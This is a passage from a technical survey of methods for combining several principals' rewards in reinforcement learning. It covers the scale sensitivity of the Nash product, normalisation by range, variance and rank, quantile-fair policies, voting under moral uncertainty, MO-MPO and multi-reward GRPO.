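Regret for the Nash product grows exponentially with the number of principals, mostly because the product's range of possible values does too. This growth therefore overstates how much harder the product is to learn. Each return can be as large as $H$, so with $n$ principals the product can be as large as $H^n$. With five principals and ten steps, the maximum is 100,000. If the other four have returns of 10, misjudging the fifth by 0.1 shifts the product by 1,000. In the proof, this amplification appears as the factor $H^{n-1}$ that multiplies the error in each return.

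The problem behind the lower bound makes this especially clear, because all the principals have identical rewards. The system has to find one action that leads to a good state with probability $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ instead of $\tfrac12$, exactly as it would with a single principal. Missing the action costs roughly

$$H^n\left[\left(\tfrac12+\Delta\right)^n - \left(\tfrac12\right)^n\right].$$

In logarithms, the same mistake costs $n\log(1+2\Delta)$, or about $2n\Delta$. The exponent disappears, as does $H$.

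The upper bound also loses its exponent. The same optimistic policy maximises the product and its logarithm, so the algorithm doesn't have to change. For positive $x$ and $y$, $\log x - \log y$ is at most $(x-y)/y$. If no principal's return falls below $v$ under any policy used during learning, Mandal and Gan's bound on the error in each return therefore gives a logarithmic regret of at most about

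$$\frac{n H^2 S\sqrt{AT}}{v}.$$

This grows only linearly with $n$ for a given $v$. The division by $v$ is a drawback, because logarithmic regret is infinite if even one policy used during learning gives any principal a return of zero. But the logarithm is the more natural measure for a scale-invariant rule, because multiplying one principal's rewards by ten multiplies regret in the product by ten but leaves regret in the logarithm unchanged.

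Researchers have studied the same question in bandits, which have a single state and one choice per round, so $H$ is 1 and the exponent has no effect. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines regret in terms of the Nash product for several agents who can exchange only limited information. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) measures regret along each actual run of the algorithm, and leaves open how this regret grows with several agents.

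### How a small constant brings the units back

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so programs usually maximise $\log(\lambda + V_i)$ or $\log(\lambda + G_i)$ for some small positive $\lambda$, which Fan and colleagues call a smoothing factor. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in a worked example of their theory and to $10^{-8}$ in their experiments.

Let $\lambda$ be 0.1 in the three-action example. To compare policies, we can multiply the terms $0.1 + V_i$. C scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and A scores 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. Now multiply principal 2's rewards by 0.01:

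| Action | Returns | Smoothed product |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.110 |
| B | (0, 0.01) | 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 |
| C | (0.6, 0.006) | 0.7 × 0.106 = 0.074 |

The rule chooses A over every other policy and mixture, so a change of unit leaves principal 2 with nothing. C remains the best policy when the scaling factor is at least 2/9. Below that, the rule mixes in some of A, and at about 0.06 or less it chooses A alone. The constant acts as a disagreement point of −0.1 that does not shrink with the rewards, so in principal 2's original units it has moved to −10.

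Scaling a reward up is harmless here because it makes the constant matter less. Fan and colleagues' test with the swords multiplied a reward by five, so it could not have revealed this problem.

A constant of $10^{-8}$ is negligible beside most returns, but it can matter if the program averages the logarithms of single-episode totals, because these totals can be exactly zero. Multiplying principal 2's rewards by 100 adds 4.6 to the logarithm in episodes where principal 2 receives something and leaves it unchanged in the others. This can reverse the ranking of two policies that differ in how often principal 2 receives nothing.

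Rounding causes a similar problem. With a grid spacing of 0.1, RAVI would round a reward of 0.01 down to zero at every step, so the running total would stay at zero.

To fix this, the constant can be tied to each principal's own scale, for instance by setting it to 10% of the highest return that principal could get. It then shrinks along with the rewards, and C wins again.

Some methods require positive rewards instead. One is Kim and colleagues' method, which computes a small portfolio of policies for decision-makers who cannot agree on a welfare function. The welfare functions they consider range from the lowest return (max-min) through the geometric mean (Nash welfare) to the plain average. For each function, the method guarantees that some policy in the portfolio achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible value. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough for a fraction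 of 60%. Nash welfare is the only one of these functions that is unaffected by rescaling one principal's rewards, so the portfolio as a whole still depends on the units.

Making negative rewards positive means adding a constant, which raises the same problem. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes an offset of 5 when calculating Nash welfare in Escape Room, a game in which agents can finish with a loss.

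### Learning the rewards from human comparisons

So far the rewards were known, or at least observable. Zhong and colleagues start from pairwise comparisons, each labelled with the party that made it. The labels are essential, as their example of two parties with opposite favourites and a compromise option shows. If the parties are equally large, the pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair, so a single reward model cannot identify the compromise.

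The method first fits a Bradley-Terry reward model for each party. The parties share a small set of learned features and differ only in how they weight them, so one party's comparisons help estimate another's reward. The method then computes a range of plausible rewards for each party and selects the policy whose lowest Nash welfare within those ranges is highest. Using the lowest value keeps the method from choosing answers that look good only because the data hardly cover them.

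Suppose there are $n$ parties with $m$ comparisons each, $D$ raw features and $q$ shared ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in each party's estimated reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(q^2 + \frac{D\,q^2\log D}{n} + \log\frac{n}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The part that depends on $D$ is divided by the number of parties, because the parties share the work of learning the features. Fitting each party separately would give an error of about $\sqrt{D/m}$. The loss in Nash welfare follows the same formula, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. Unlike Mandal and Gan's bound, this one does not grow exponentially, because Zhong and colleagues measure welfare by the geometric mean and keep every return away from zero. The rate is the same for average and max-min welfare.

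On simulated data from 24 parties in three groups with different preferences, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than separate estimates did, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two versions that pooled the parties stayed well short of the best Nash welfare however much data they had. This matches the theory, but the simulation was built so that one reward model could not represent all three groups.

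To keep returns positive, Zhong and colleagues add the same constant, $C_0$, to every party's reward, and it must be larger than any unshifted reward the fitted model could produce. They note that its value may affect which policy maximises the product. The constant also undermines scale invariance, because when $C_0$ is large, the product of the terms $C_0 + V_i$ ranks policies almost as the sum of the $V_i$ does.

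In the three-action example with $C_0 = 4$, action C has the highest product, 4.6 × 4.6 = 21.2, against 20 for A and for B. If principal 2's rewards triple, C scores 4.6 × 5.8 = 26.7 and B scores 4 × 7 = 28, so the highest product now belongs to B, principal 2's favourite. In a Bradley-Terry model, a principal's rewards can triple simply because its annotators are three times as consistent.

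## Measuring each policy by its place on the principal's own scale

A return of 0.6 means little until we know what other returns the principal could have got. If they run from 0 to 1, then 0.6 is 60% of the way up, but if they run from 0.59 to 0.61, it is only halfway. Several rules therefore replace each return with its position among all the returns that the same principal could get, and then combine the positions. The calculation uses no fixed constant, so stretching or shifting a principal's rewards doesn't change the positions.

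### Four measures of position

The simplest measure is range normalisation, which sets each principal's worst available return to 0 and the best to 1:

$$u_i(\pi) = \frac{V_i(\pi) - \min V_i}{\max V_i - \min V_i}.$$

The rule that maximises the sum of these scores has been called relative utilitarianism since Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from a set of axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism*. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer variance normalisation, which subtracts the principal's average return over all the options and divides by the standard deviation. Someone must therefore first decide how much weight each option gets in that average.

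The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, starts from a disagreement point $d$. It divides each principal's gain, $V_i - d_i$, by the largest gain that principal could get without pushing anyone else below $d$. With two principals, it selects the Pareto optimal policy that gives both the same fraction. If $d$ consists of everyone's worst returns, this is max-min applied to range-normalised scores.

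A principal's rank for a policy is the share of all policies that the principal likes no better than that one. In the three-action example, C has a rank of 60% for both principals if every mixture of A, B and C counts equally.

| Measure | What counts as equal between principals |
|---|---|
| Range | Moving from one's worst policy to one's best |
| Variance | Moving by one standard deviation of one's returns |
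| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Getting the same fraction of one's largest possible gain |
| Rank | Doing better than the same share of policies |

One argument shows that all four are affine-invariant. If principal $i$'s returns change from $V_i$ to $cV_i + b$, with $c > 0$, then $b$ drops out of the difference between any two returns and $c$ multiplies it, as with the gains in the Nash product. Range, standard deviation, gain and largest gain are all built from such differences, so $c$ cancels when we divide one by another. The rank stays the same because each policy still beats exactly the same others. The scores do not change, and neither does any choice that depends only on the scores. (For Kalai-Smorodinsky, $d$ must again be the return of a named outcome.)

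All of these rules select C in the three-action example because the two principals' positions are mirror images. Nalebuff's *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* gives a less symmetrical example, in which Abe and Bea are dividing one serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, while Abe is full after two thirds. Neither gets any if they fail to agree.

| Rule | Abe's share | Bea's share | Abe's score | Bea's score |
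|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Nash product | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Relative utilitarianism gives food to Abe first because a spoonful moves him further up his scale than it moves Bea up hers. Kalai-Smorodinsky equalizes their scores, so it gives Abe less because each spoonful raises his score more. Nalebuff keeps Nash's conditions but applies independence of irrelevant alternatives only when both sides' fallbacks and best possible results stay the same. He shows that any rule meeting these conditions falls in a range with relative utilitarianism at one end and Kalai-Smorodinsky at the other.

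### Range or variance

Dhillon and Mertens weaken Kenneth Arrow's conditions on collective decisions, mainly by letting the group respond to how intensely people prefer one lottery to another. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation, which also makes clear what the rule assumes. Suppose we could move one percentage point of probability from principal 1's favourite outcome to principal 1's least favourite, without affecting anyone else. How many points would principal 2 have to move in the other direction to make up for it? For relative utilitarianism, the answer is always one. Börgers and Choo get this rate from three conditions, on top of unanimity:

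- The rate between two people depends only on the preferences of those two.
- It stays the same when people change their minds about a redundant option, meaning one that everybody considers equivalent to some lottery over the other options.
- The rule treats everyone alike.

Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. They state that they are describing a planner whose choices fit these conditions, and they do not argue that a planner ought to choose this way.

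Others have argued that a planner should not use the 0-1 scale. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, remark that economists have criticised it almost as often as they have used it. In R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's example, a rich person and a poor person face a gamble over one dollar. If that is the only decision, the scale gives them the same stake in it. Defenders reply that the scale is a rule of fairness, not a claim about how much anyone enjoys anything. That answers the objection that the scale gets people's psychology wrong, but the poor person may still find the rule unfair.

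Fleurbaey and Zuber also point out that some problems have no best outcome, since income has no upper limit. Their proposal gives a small gain at the poverty line the same value for everyone, so it doesn't depend on anyone's best or worst outcome. It does require a good, such as consumption, that everyone measures in the same way.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to the range on different grounds. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they note that comparing people is a problem of the same form. They hold that theories believed to the same degree should have "equal say". In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family.

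On the absolutist theory's scale, lying is a drop from the top to the bottom, which equals 20 billion lives on the utilitarian scale. With 1% credence in the absolutist theory, Sophie therefore could not tell a lie that saved fewer than about 200 million people. With a credence of one in 100 million, she still could not tell a lie that saved fewer than 200. This happens because the absolutist theory puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts almost every option near the middle. The same problem would arise if one principal's reward were always 0 or 1 and another's had rare extremes.

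Equalising the variance reduces this imbalance, and two further arguments support it. First, if we treat a theory's list of values as a point in space, its distance from the nearest list with all values equal is proportional to the standard deviation. A theory with all values equal has no influence, so equal variance puts every theory equally far from having no influence. This assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest single deviation, the argument supports equalising the range instead. Second, only variance normalisation equalises the expected gain, by each theory's own values, from giving that theory a little more credence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call their conclusion tentative, and I think the case against the range is stronger than the case for the variance in particular.

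### An action that nobody wants

An unwanted action D with returns (0, −1) already shifted the Nash product when gains were counted from each principal's worst return. Now let D give (0, −4), like a programme that bores principal 1 and that principal 2 cannot stand. B is just as good for principal 1 and far better for principal 2, so no sensible rule would select D. But principal 2's returns now run from −4 to 1, and the range-normalised scores change:

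| Action | Returns | Principal 1's score | Principal 2's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| D | (0, −4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without D, C won by 1.2 to 1. With D, relative utilitarianism selects A, and principal 2's return drops from 0.6 to 0. Principal 2's returns from A, B and C are unchanged, but the difference between B and A has shrunk from the whole of principal 2's scale to a fifth of it. This has the same effect as dividing principal 2's weight in an ordinary sum by five. The choice moves to A once principal 2's return from D is below −0.5.

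The other rules move in the same direction, though not all of them as far:

| Rule | Selection once D is available | Principal 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | A | 0 |
| Sum of variance-normalised returns | A | 0 |
| Nash product, counted from worst returns | A | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, counted from worst returns | 62% A, 38% C | 0.23 |
| Highest sum of ranks | 28% A, 72% C | 0.43 |
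| Highest minimum rank | 23% A, 77% C | 0.46 |

For the Nash product, A now scores 1 × 4 = 4 and C scores 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76. (The variance calculation weights each action equally. Weighting all mixtures evenly would give the same result.) Ranks also change, but less, because they compress large gaps. Mixtures that contain D fill the bottom of principal 2's ranking, so A, previously principal 2's worst policy, now ranks above 70% of them.

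Deleting options that are worse for somebody and better for nobody would solve the problem here, but not if one principal liked D even slightly better than the alternatives. Nalebuff's defence is that the zero point in a negotiation is the result of failing to agree, so it is relevant even though nobody would choose it. If we fix that result at (0, 0) and ignore policies that leave anyone below it, D has no effect on relative utilitarianism or Kalai-Smorodinsky. The top of each scale still depends on which policies are available, and a general theorem implies some dependence of this kind.

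### Ranks as volumes

To rank policies in a problem with many states, we seem to need a list of them, and the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues avoid the list by measuring volumes. Every policy corresponds to a point in the polytope of occupancy measures, so the rank of a policy $\pi$ is

$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of the region where principal } i\text{'s return is at most } V_i(\pi)}{\text{volume of the whole polytope}}.$$

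The boundary of that region is flat because the return is linear in the occupancy measure. Calculating the rank therefore means cutting the polytope once and measuring the volume of one piece, which known randomised algorithms can estimate efficiently.

These ranks contain more information than an ordinary ranking of A, B and C. If principal 2's reward for C fell from 0.6 to 0.1, C's rank would fall from 60% to 10%, because principal 2 would prefer many more mixtures of A and B to C.

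These ranks let Alamdari and colleagues adapt several methods from voting theory. One is the proportional veto core, in which any x% of the principals can block x% of the policies. To find a policy that no group can block, the principals take turns cutting off the part of the polytope they like least, each removing roughly $1/n$ of the volume. The result depends somewhat on the order. In the three-action example, whoever goes first gets a return of about 0.55 and the other gets about 0.63.

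Another is quantile fairness, where a policy is $q$-quantile fair if its rank is at least $q$ for every principal. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a policy with $q = 1/e$, or about 37%, always exists for any number of principals, whatever their rewards. The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum showed in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each principal's indifference surface through the centre is such a cut, so every principal likes the central policy at least as well as $1/e$ of all policies.

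No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose there are as many principals as actions, and each dislikes a different action and is indifferent between the rest. Some action must get at least its even share of the probability, and as the number of actions grows, the rank for the principal who dislikes it cannot stay above $1/e$. (The paper's own example has each principal like a different action. That gives about 63% in large problems, but reversing the rewards repairs it.)

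The central policy does not depend on the principals' rewards, so the more useful rule is the one that makes the lowest rank as high as possible, which Alamdari and colleagues call max-quantile. For a proposed $q$, the program finds the return that each principal needs for that rank, then uses linear programming to check whether one policy can deliver all of them. It raises or lowers $q$ until it finds the highest achievable value. In the three-action example, the central policy gives both principals a rank of 47%, and max-quantile selects C at 60%. If several policies tie, Alamdari and colleagues suggest taking the one with the largest sum of returns. These returns must be range-normalised, or the tie-break will depend on the units of each principal's reward.

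The remaining methods count votes. Under Borda count, a policy's score is the sum of its ranks. A $q$-quantile fair policy achieves at least a fraction $q$ of the best possible Borda score, since no rank can exceed 1. Finding the policy with the best score is harder, because each principal's rank rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as its return increases, and a sum of such curves can have many peaks. If the best policy puts every principal on the upper part of the curve, ordinary convex optimisation finds it. In general, the complexity of the problem is unknown.

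In approval voting, each principal approves every policy whose rank is at least some threshold $\alpha$, and a policy with the most approvals is selected. Finding such a policy is easy for thresholds up to $1/e$, because some policy has everyone's approval, but NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8. At $\alpha = 1$, principals approve only their optimal policies, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than a $1/\sqrt{n}$ share of the maximum number of approvals.

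The proof for $\alpha = 1$ starts from the notoriously hard problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. It turns this into a decision process by treating each point as a principal and each link as a dispute between two principals. Each dispute is a state with one action for each side, so two principals can both get their optimal policy only if they have no dispute. The largest group that can all be satisfied is therefore the largest set of unlinked points. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, with one yes-or-no variable per principal for approval voting.

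### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who watches five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, so the simulation has $3^5 = 243$ states. At each step the inspector can do nothing or visit one warehouse, which returns it to normal. An unvisited warehouse moves to the next stage with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8.

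Each principal cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points, multiplied by a personal factor, for an incident at one of them. The factor ranges from 0.25 to the number of principals, so with five principals, one principal's factor may be twenty times another's. Every principal also loses one point for each visit. One setting has five principals who each care about a different warehouse, and the other has ten who each care about a random selection.

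The table gives averages over ten random instances. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare is the geometric mean. Both use range-normalised returns.

| Rule | Gini, 5 principals | Nash welfare, 5 principals | Gini, 10 principals | Nash welfare, 10 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Max-min | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
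| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five principals, the plain sum almost ignored one of them. Max-min did better but still treated them very unequally, because a principal whose reward scale uses large penalties looks badly off. Max-quantile and Borda count treated all five almost equally. With ten principals, max-quantile remained the most equal, though its Nash welfare was slightly lower.

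The large differences confirm that the plain sum and max-min go wrong when principals use different units, but they don't show that ranks are needed to fix this. The plain sum and max-min were run on raw returns, while every rule was evaluated on range-normalised returns. The comparison left out natural competitors such as max-min on the normalised returns, relative utilitarianism and a Nash product. I expect that at least the normalised max-min would come close to max-quantile on the Gini index.

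The computation was manageable at this size. Sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the ranks took up to two hours, and each rule then took less than ten minutes to run. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of principals, states or actions will require better algorithms.

### What it means to count policies equally

A policy's rank depends on how we count the policies below it. Measuring by volume counts every occupancy measure equally, but this depends on how we describe the problem, so it is less neutral than it sounds.

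Duplicating B, which shifted the zero point set by a random policy, also changes the ranks. The polytope gains a dimension, and policies that mostly play B take up a larger share of it. C's rank rises from 60% to 84% for principal 1 and falls from 60% to 36% for principal 2. With $m$ copies of B, the two ranks are $1 - 0.4^m$ and $0.6^m$, so five copies make them 99% and 8%. Max-quantile then favours principal 2. With two copies, it selects 27% B and 73% C, which raises principal 2's return from 0.60 to 0.71 and lowers principal 1's from 0.60 to 0.44.

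Armstrong (2018), in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, uses such duplicates to compare methods of normalisation. Duplicates don't affect normalisation by range, since copying a policy cannot change the best or worst return. They do affect normalisation by variance, though duplicating B in the three-action example raises principal 2's relative weight by only about 4%, and the choice remains C.

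Armstrong worries more about irrelevant observations. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the system faces a situation that matters only to principal 1 or only to principal 2. Now suppose the system can also see, in principal 2's situation, whether a document is in blue or black ink, which are equally likely. A policy can act differently for each colour, so good and bad actions average out more often. If every deterministic policy counts equally, the variance of principal 2's return halves and principal 2's weight rises by 41%, although neither principal cares about the ink. Armstrong concludes that the range, which looked like the crudest method, has the best formal properties. He is still uneasy that it depends on the worst possible policy, which could invite extortion.

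Even without duplicates, we can count policies equally in more than one way. In Luo and Pappas's example from the first section, the policy halfway between two others in occupancy chooses the first policy's action on 75% of visits. A principal who prefers the first policy ranks the halfway policy at 50% if we count occupancy measures equally, but at 75% if we count action probabilities equally.

A policy can also rank high for a principal while giving it a low return. Suppose there is one state with 100 actions and a principal likes only one of them. Nearly all mixtures give that action very little probability, so a policy that plays it 5% of the time beats 99.4% of them, even though the principal gets only a twentieth of the possible return. In large problems, it therefore makes sense to report the range-normalised return alongside the rank.

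Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord face the same difficulty, because a variance also needs a measure over options. They propose using the probabilities that the decision-maker would assign, before any evidence, to facing each set of options. These probabilities stay fixed as the decision-maker learns. They prefer this to normalising afresh for each decision, which can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A, and which gives every theory the same stake in every decision. They accept that their version would be hard to use in practice.

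### Ethical theories as principals

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned variance normalisation into a learning algorithm. Their principals are ethical theories, weighted by the designer's credence in each. They used small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the system intervenes. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed, and a deontological theory counts only the harm the system itself causes. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten changed the system's choice under a weighted sum but not under variance normalisation.

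Their method, variance voting, compares actions at each step instead of whole policies. In state $s$, the system picks the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the credence, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the future return that theory $i$ can expect, and $\mu_i(s)$ is its average over the actions. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is an average over all the states the system visits. This lets a theory have more influence when more is at stake for it: with two actions and a separate normalisation for each decision, every theory that cared at all would care equally.

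The returns $Q_i$ have to be calculated on the assumption that the system will keep following the compromise. Ordinary Q-learning instead calculates them as if theory $i$ alone will determine every action from the next step on. In one test, the system could save the people on the track by lying to a guard and then pushing a large man in front of the trolley. With ordinary Q-learning, the system often lied and then didn't push, which is pointless or worse under both theories.

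The alternative, Nash voting, resembles Shelton's household. Each theory becomes a separate learner that gets a budget of votes for the whole episode and learns to spend them to its own advantage. The budgets are equal, so the units of their rewards don't matter. But the learners vote tactically, and when there is only one decision, each spends all its votes on its favourite action. The theory with more credence then wins, no matter how little it has at stake.

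A trolley problem with three options shows the difference:

| Theory | Push the large man | Divert the trolley to 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise when X is large. Nash voting almost never chose it, while variance voting chose it whenever the credences were similar. If we treat this as a single choice with X = 10 and equal credences, the variance-normalised scores are about 0.97 for diverting, −0.43 for doing nothing and −0.55 for pushing.

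Variance voting and Nash voting are more closely related than these results suggest, because Nash voting reduces to variance voting when theories cannot vote tactically. Suppose a theory's votes must be a rescaled and shifted copy of its returns, and each vote uses an amount of budget equal to its square. Shifting the votes does not affect which action wins, so the theory centres them on zero to use the least budget. It then scales them up until the budget runs out, which amounts to dividing the centred returns by their standard deviation. Ecoffet and Lehman prove this for a fixed sequence of states.

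Variance voting has the problem with unwanted actions that D illustrated. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. Under variance voting, the system never chose doomsday but switched the trolley much less often, while Nash voting was unaffected. In a simplified calculation with one decision, equal credences and X spread evenly between 1 and 10, variance voting diverts the trolley from X people to one person when X is above about 6. With doomsday available, X would have to be above about 32, because most of utilitarianism's influence goes toward opposing an option that the system would not have chosen anyway.

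These experiments illustrate the methods more than they test them. Each used a single training run in a tiny world, and Nash voting was often so unstable that Ecoffet and Lehman picked the result that looked closest to an equilibrium. Variance voting was steadier, but they construct a case where it can never settle, because its weights depend on which states the system visits, and those depend on the weights. In their example, choosing one theory's preferred action leads to a state that raises that theory's variance to 1,300, against 1,252 for the other. That theory loses influence, so the system switches to the other theory's preferred action, and then the other theory loses influence in the same way. Choosing each action half the time would be stable, but a method that always takes the highest-scoring action cannot do that. Ecoffet and Lehman outline a version that learns probabilities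 instead, which they expect to converge but did not test.

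## Giving each reward equal influence on the training updates

All the rules so far, apart from Ecoffet and Lehman's voting schemes, specify which policy is best, and training is only a means of finding it. Many practical methods instead fix how much influence each reward has on training and accept whatever policy results. Such a method can make every training update independent of the rewards' units without stating what the finished policy should maximise. Giving the rewards equal influence on the updates does not guarantee a good policy, or even a Pareto optimal one.

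### A budget of votes

Shelton's household system already worked like this. Each principal has one unit of effort to spread over the situations the system can be in, and it votes for actions in each situation. If principal $i$ puts effort $\alpha_i(x)$ into situation $x$ and gives action $a$ a share $v_i(x,a)$ of its vote there, the policy is a weighted average:

$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i(x,a)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)}.$$

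The algorithm votes on the principals' behalf. It tries out policies, records the average rewards, and fits a curve to each principal's returns. The curve's parameters are a preferred policy, the importance of each situation, and two constants for the scale and the zero point. The algorithm then looks for a Nash equilibrium between the principals' votes. The two constants don't affect the equilibrium, because they don't change which votes maximise a return.

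Shelton's algorithm stores each principal's preferences instead of their votes, so it can recalculate the votes when someone leaves the room. Suppose principal 1 wants only one action and principal 2 wants an equal mixture of that action and another. While both are present, principal 2's best vote is entirely for the other action. If principal 1 left and the vote stayed the same, principal 2 would get the other action every time. Recalculating the vote from principal 2's stored preferences gives principal 2 the mixture.

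Shelton tested the method on two loops that meet in the middle, with principal 1's reward on the left loop and principal 2's on the right. Each reward sits behind a one-way door, so the system has to complete the loop to get back, and a tenth of its moves go the wrong way. The algorithm consistently found a solution in which both principals spent most of their effort on the middle state, where they disagreed and the decision mattered. The system picked a direction at random there, then went quickly round the chosen loop. Averaging the two principals' ideal policies would have been much worse, because the system would have kept changing direction near the middle. Maximizing the sum of the rewards doesn't require the system to visit both loops, because circling one forever is optimal.

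The method does less well in the three-action example. In a single state, moving a vote from C to A raises principal 1's return whatever principal 2 does, and principal 2 has the same reason to vote for B. If both vote to maximise their actual returns, the system tosses a coin between A and B, though both principals would prefer C to this coin toss. (Shelton's fitted curves only approximate the returns and would leave some weight on C.) The equilibrium doesn't depend on either principal's reward units, but it is not Pareto optimal.

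### A limit on how far each reward can move the policy

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, control influence by limiting how far each reward can move the policy in one update. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It is calculated from probabilities alone, so the units of the rewards don't enter into it. Their method, MO-MPO, repeats three steps:

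1. For each principal $k$, estimate $Q_k(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy.
2. Find the action probabilities $q_k$ that raise principal $k$'s return most, while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy within a limit $\varepsilon_k$.
3. Fit one new policy to all the $q_k$ together.

The second step has an exact solution:

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right).$$

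The number $\eta_k$ is called a temperature. A high temperature keeps $q_k$ close to the current policy $\pi$, and a low one lets it move further. The algorithm chooses the temperature that uses up the limit, which it finds by minimising

$$\eta\,\varepsilon_k + \eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\right].$$

If we multiply $Q_k$ by $c$ and write $\eta$ as $c\,\eta'$, then $c$ cancels inside the exponential and becomes a factor of the whole expression. The minimum is therefore at the same $\eta'$ as before, so the temperature grows by a factor of $c$. Since $cQ_k/(c\eta_k) = Q_k/\eta_k$, the distribution $q_k$ is unchanged. Adding a constant to $Q_k$ also leaves $q_k$ unchanged, because it multiplies the weight of every action by the same factor.

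Abdolmaleki and colleagues checked this in a task with one state, three actions and two rewards. When they multiplied the first reward by 20, a version that used a weighted sum switched to the action that scored highest on that reward, even with a weight of 0.1 on the first reward and 0.9 on the second. MO-MPO learned the same policies as before.

In the three-action example with both limits at 0.01, MO-MPO settles on about 87% C and 6% each of A and B, which gives each principal 0.59. As the policy approaches C, its returns vary less, so the temperatures fall until each principal can again use up its limit, one pulling the policy towards A and the other towards B. With limits of 0.001, the share of C rises to almost 99%. The loss is small, but always choosing C would be better for both principals, so no sensible measure of welfare has its maximum at the policy where training stops.

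MO-MPO did well on simulated robots. In one task, a humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues made the energy penalty ten times larger, MO-MPO still learned to run well, but the weighted version no longer did. They compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results is worse than at least one of the policies found, so larger is better. With the larger penalty, hypervolume was $6.9 \times 10^7$ for MO-MPO and $2.6 \times 10^7$ for the weighted version.

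The two methods tied on a task whose rewards had similar scales and did not conflict. On another task, in which a humanoid had to imitate recorded human movement, the weighted version had the larger hypervolume, by 3.86 to 3.41 (in millionths). Abdolmaleki and colleagues reply that this was partly because it found policies that gave one objective far too much or too little priority, and that their own policies produced more natural movement. A developer who thinks one reward should count for more can give it a larger limit, which still requires judging the rewards' relative importance but not knowing their units.

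### Why GRPO follows the reward with the largest spread

Language-model training commonly uses GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If there are several rewards, developers usually add them before calculating the advantage.

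Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out how much each reward then matters. Within a group, the advantage is just the total score, shifted and rescaled, so its correlation with one reward equals that reward's correlation with the total. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the covariance of the first with the total is $\sigma_1^2$, and so

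$$\text{Corr}(R_1, A) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

If the two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are $1/\sqrt{26}$ (about 0.20) and $5/\sqrt{26}$ (about 0.98), so the training signal is almost entirely the second reward.

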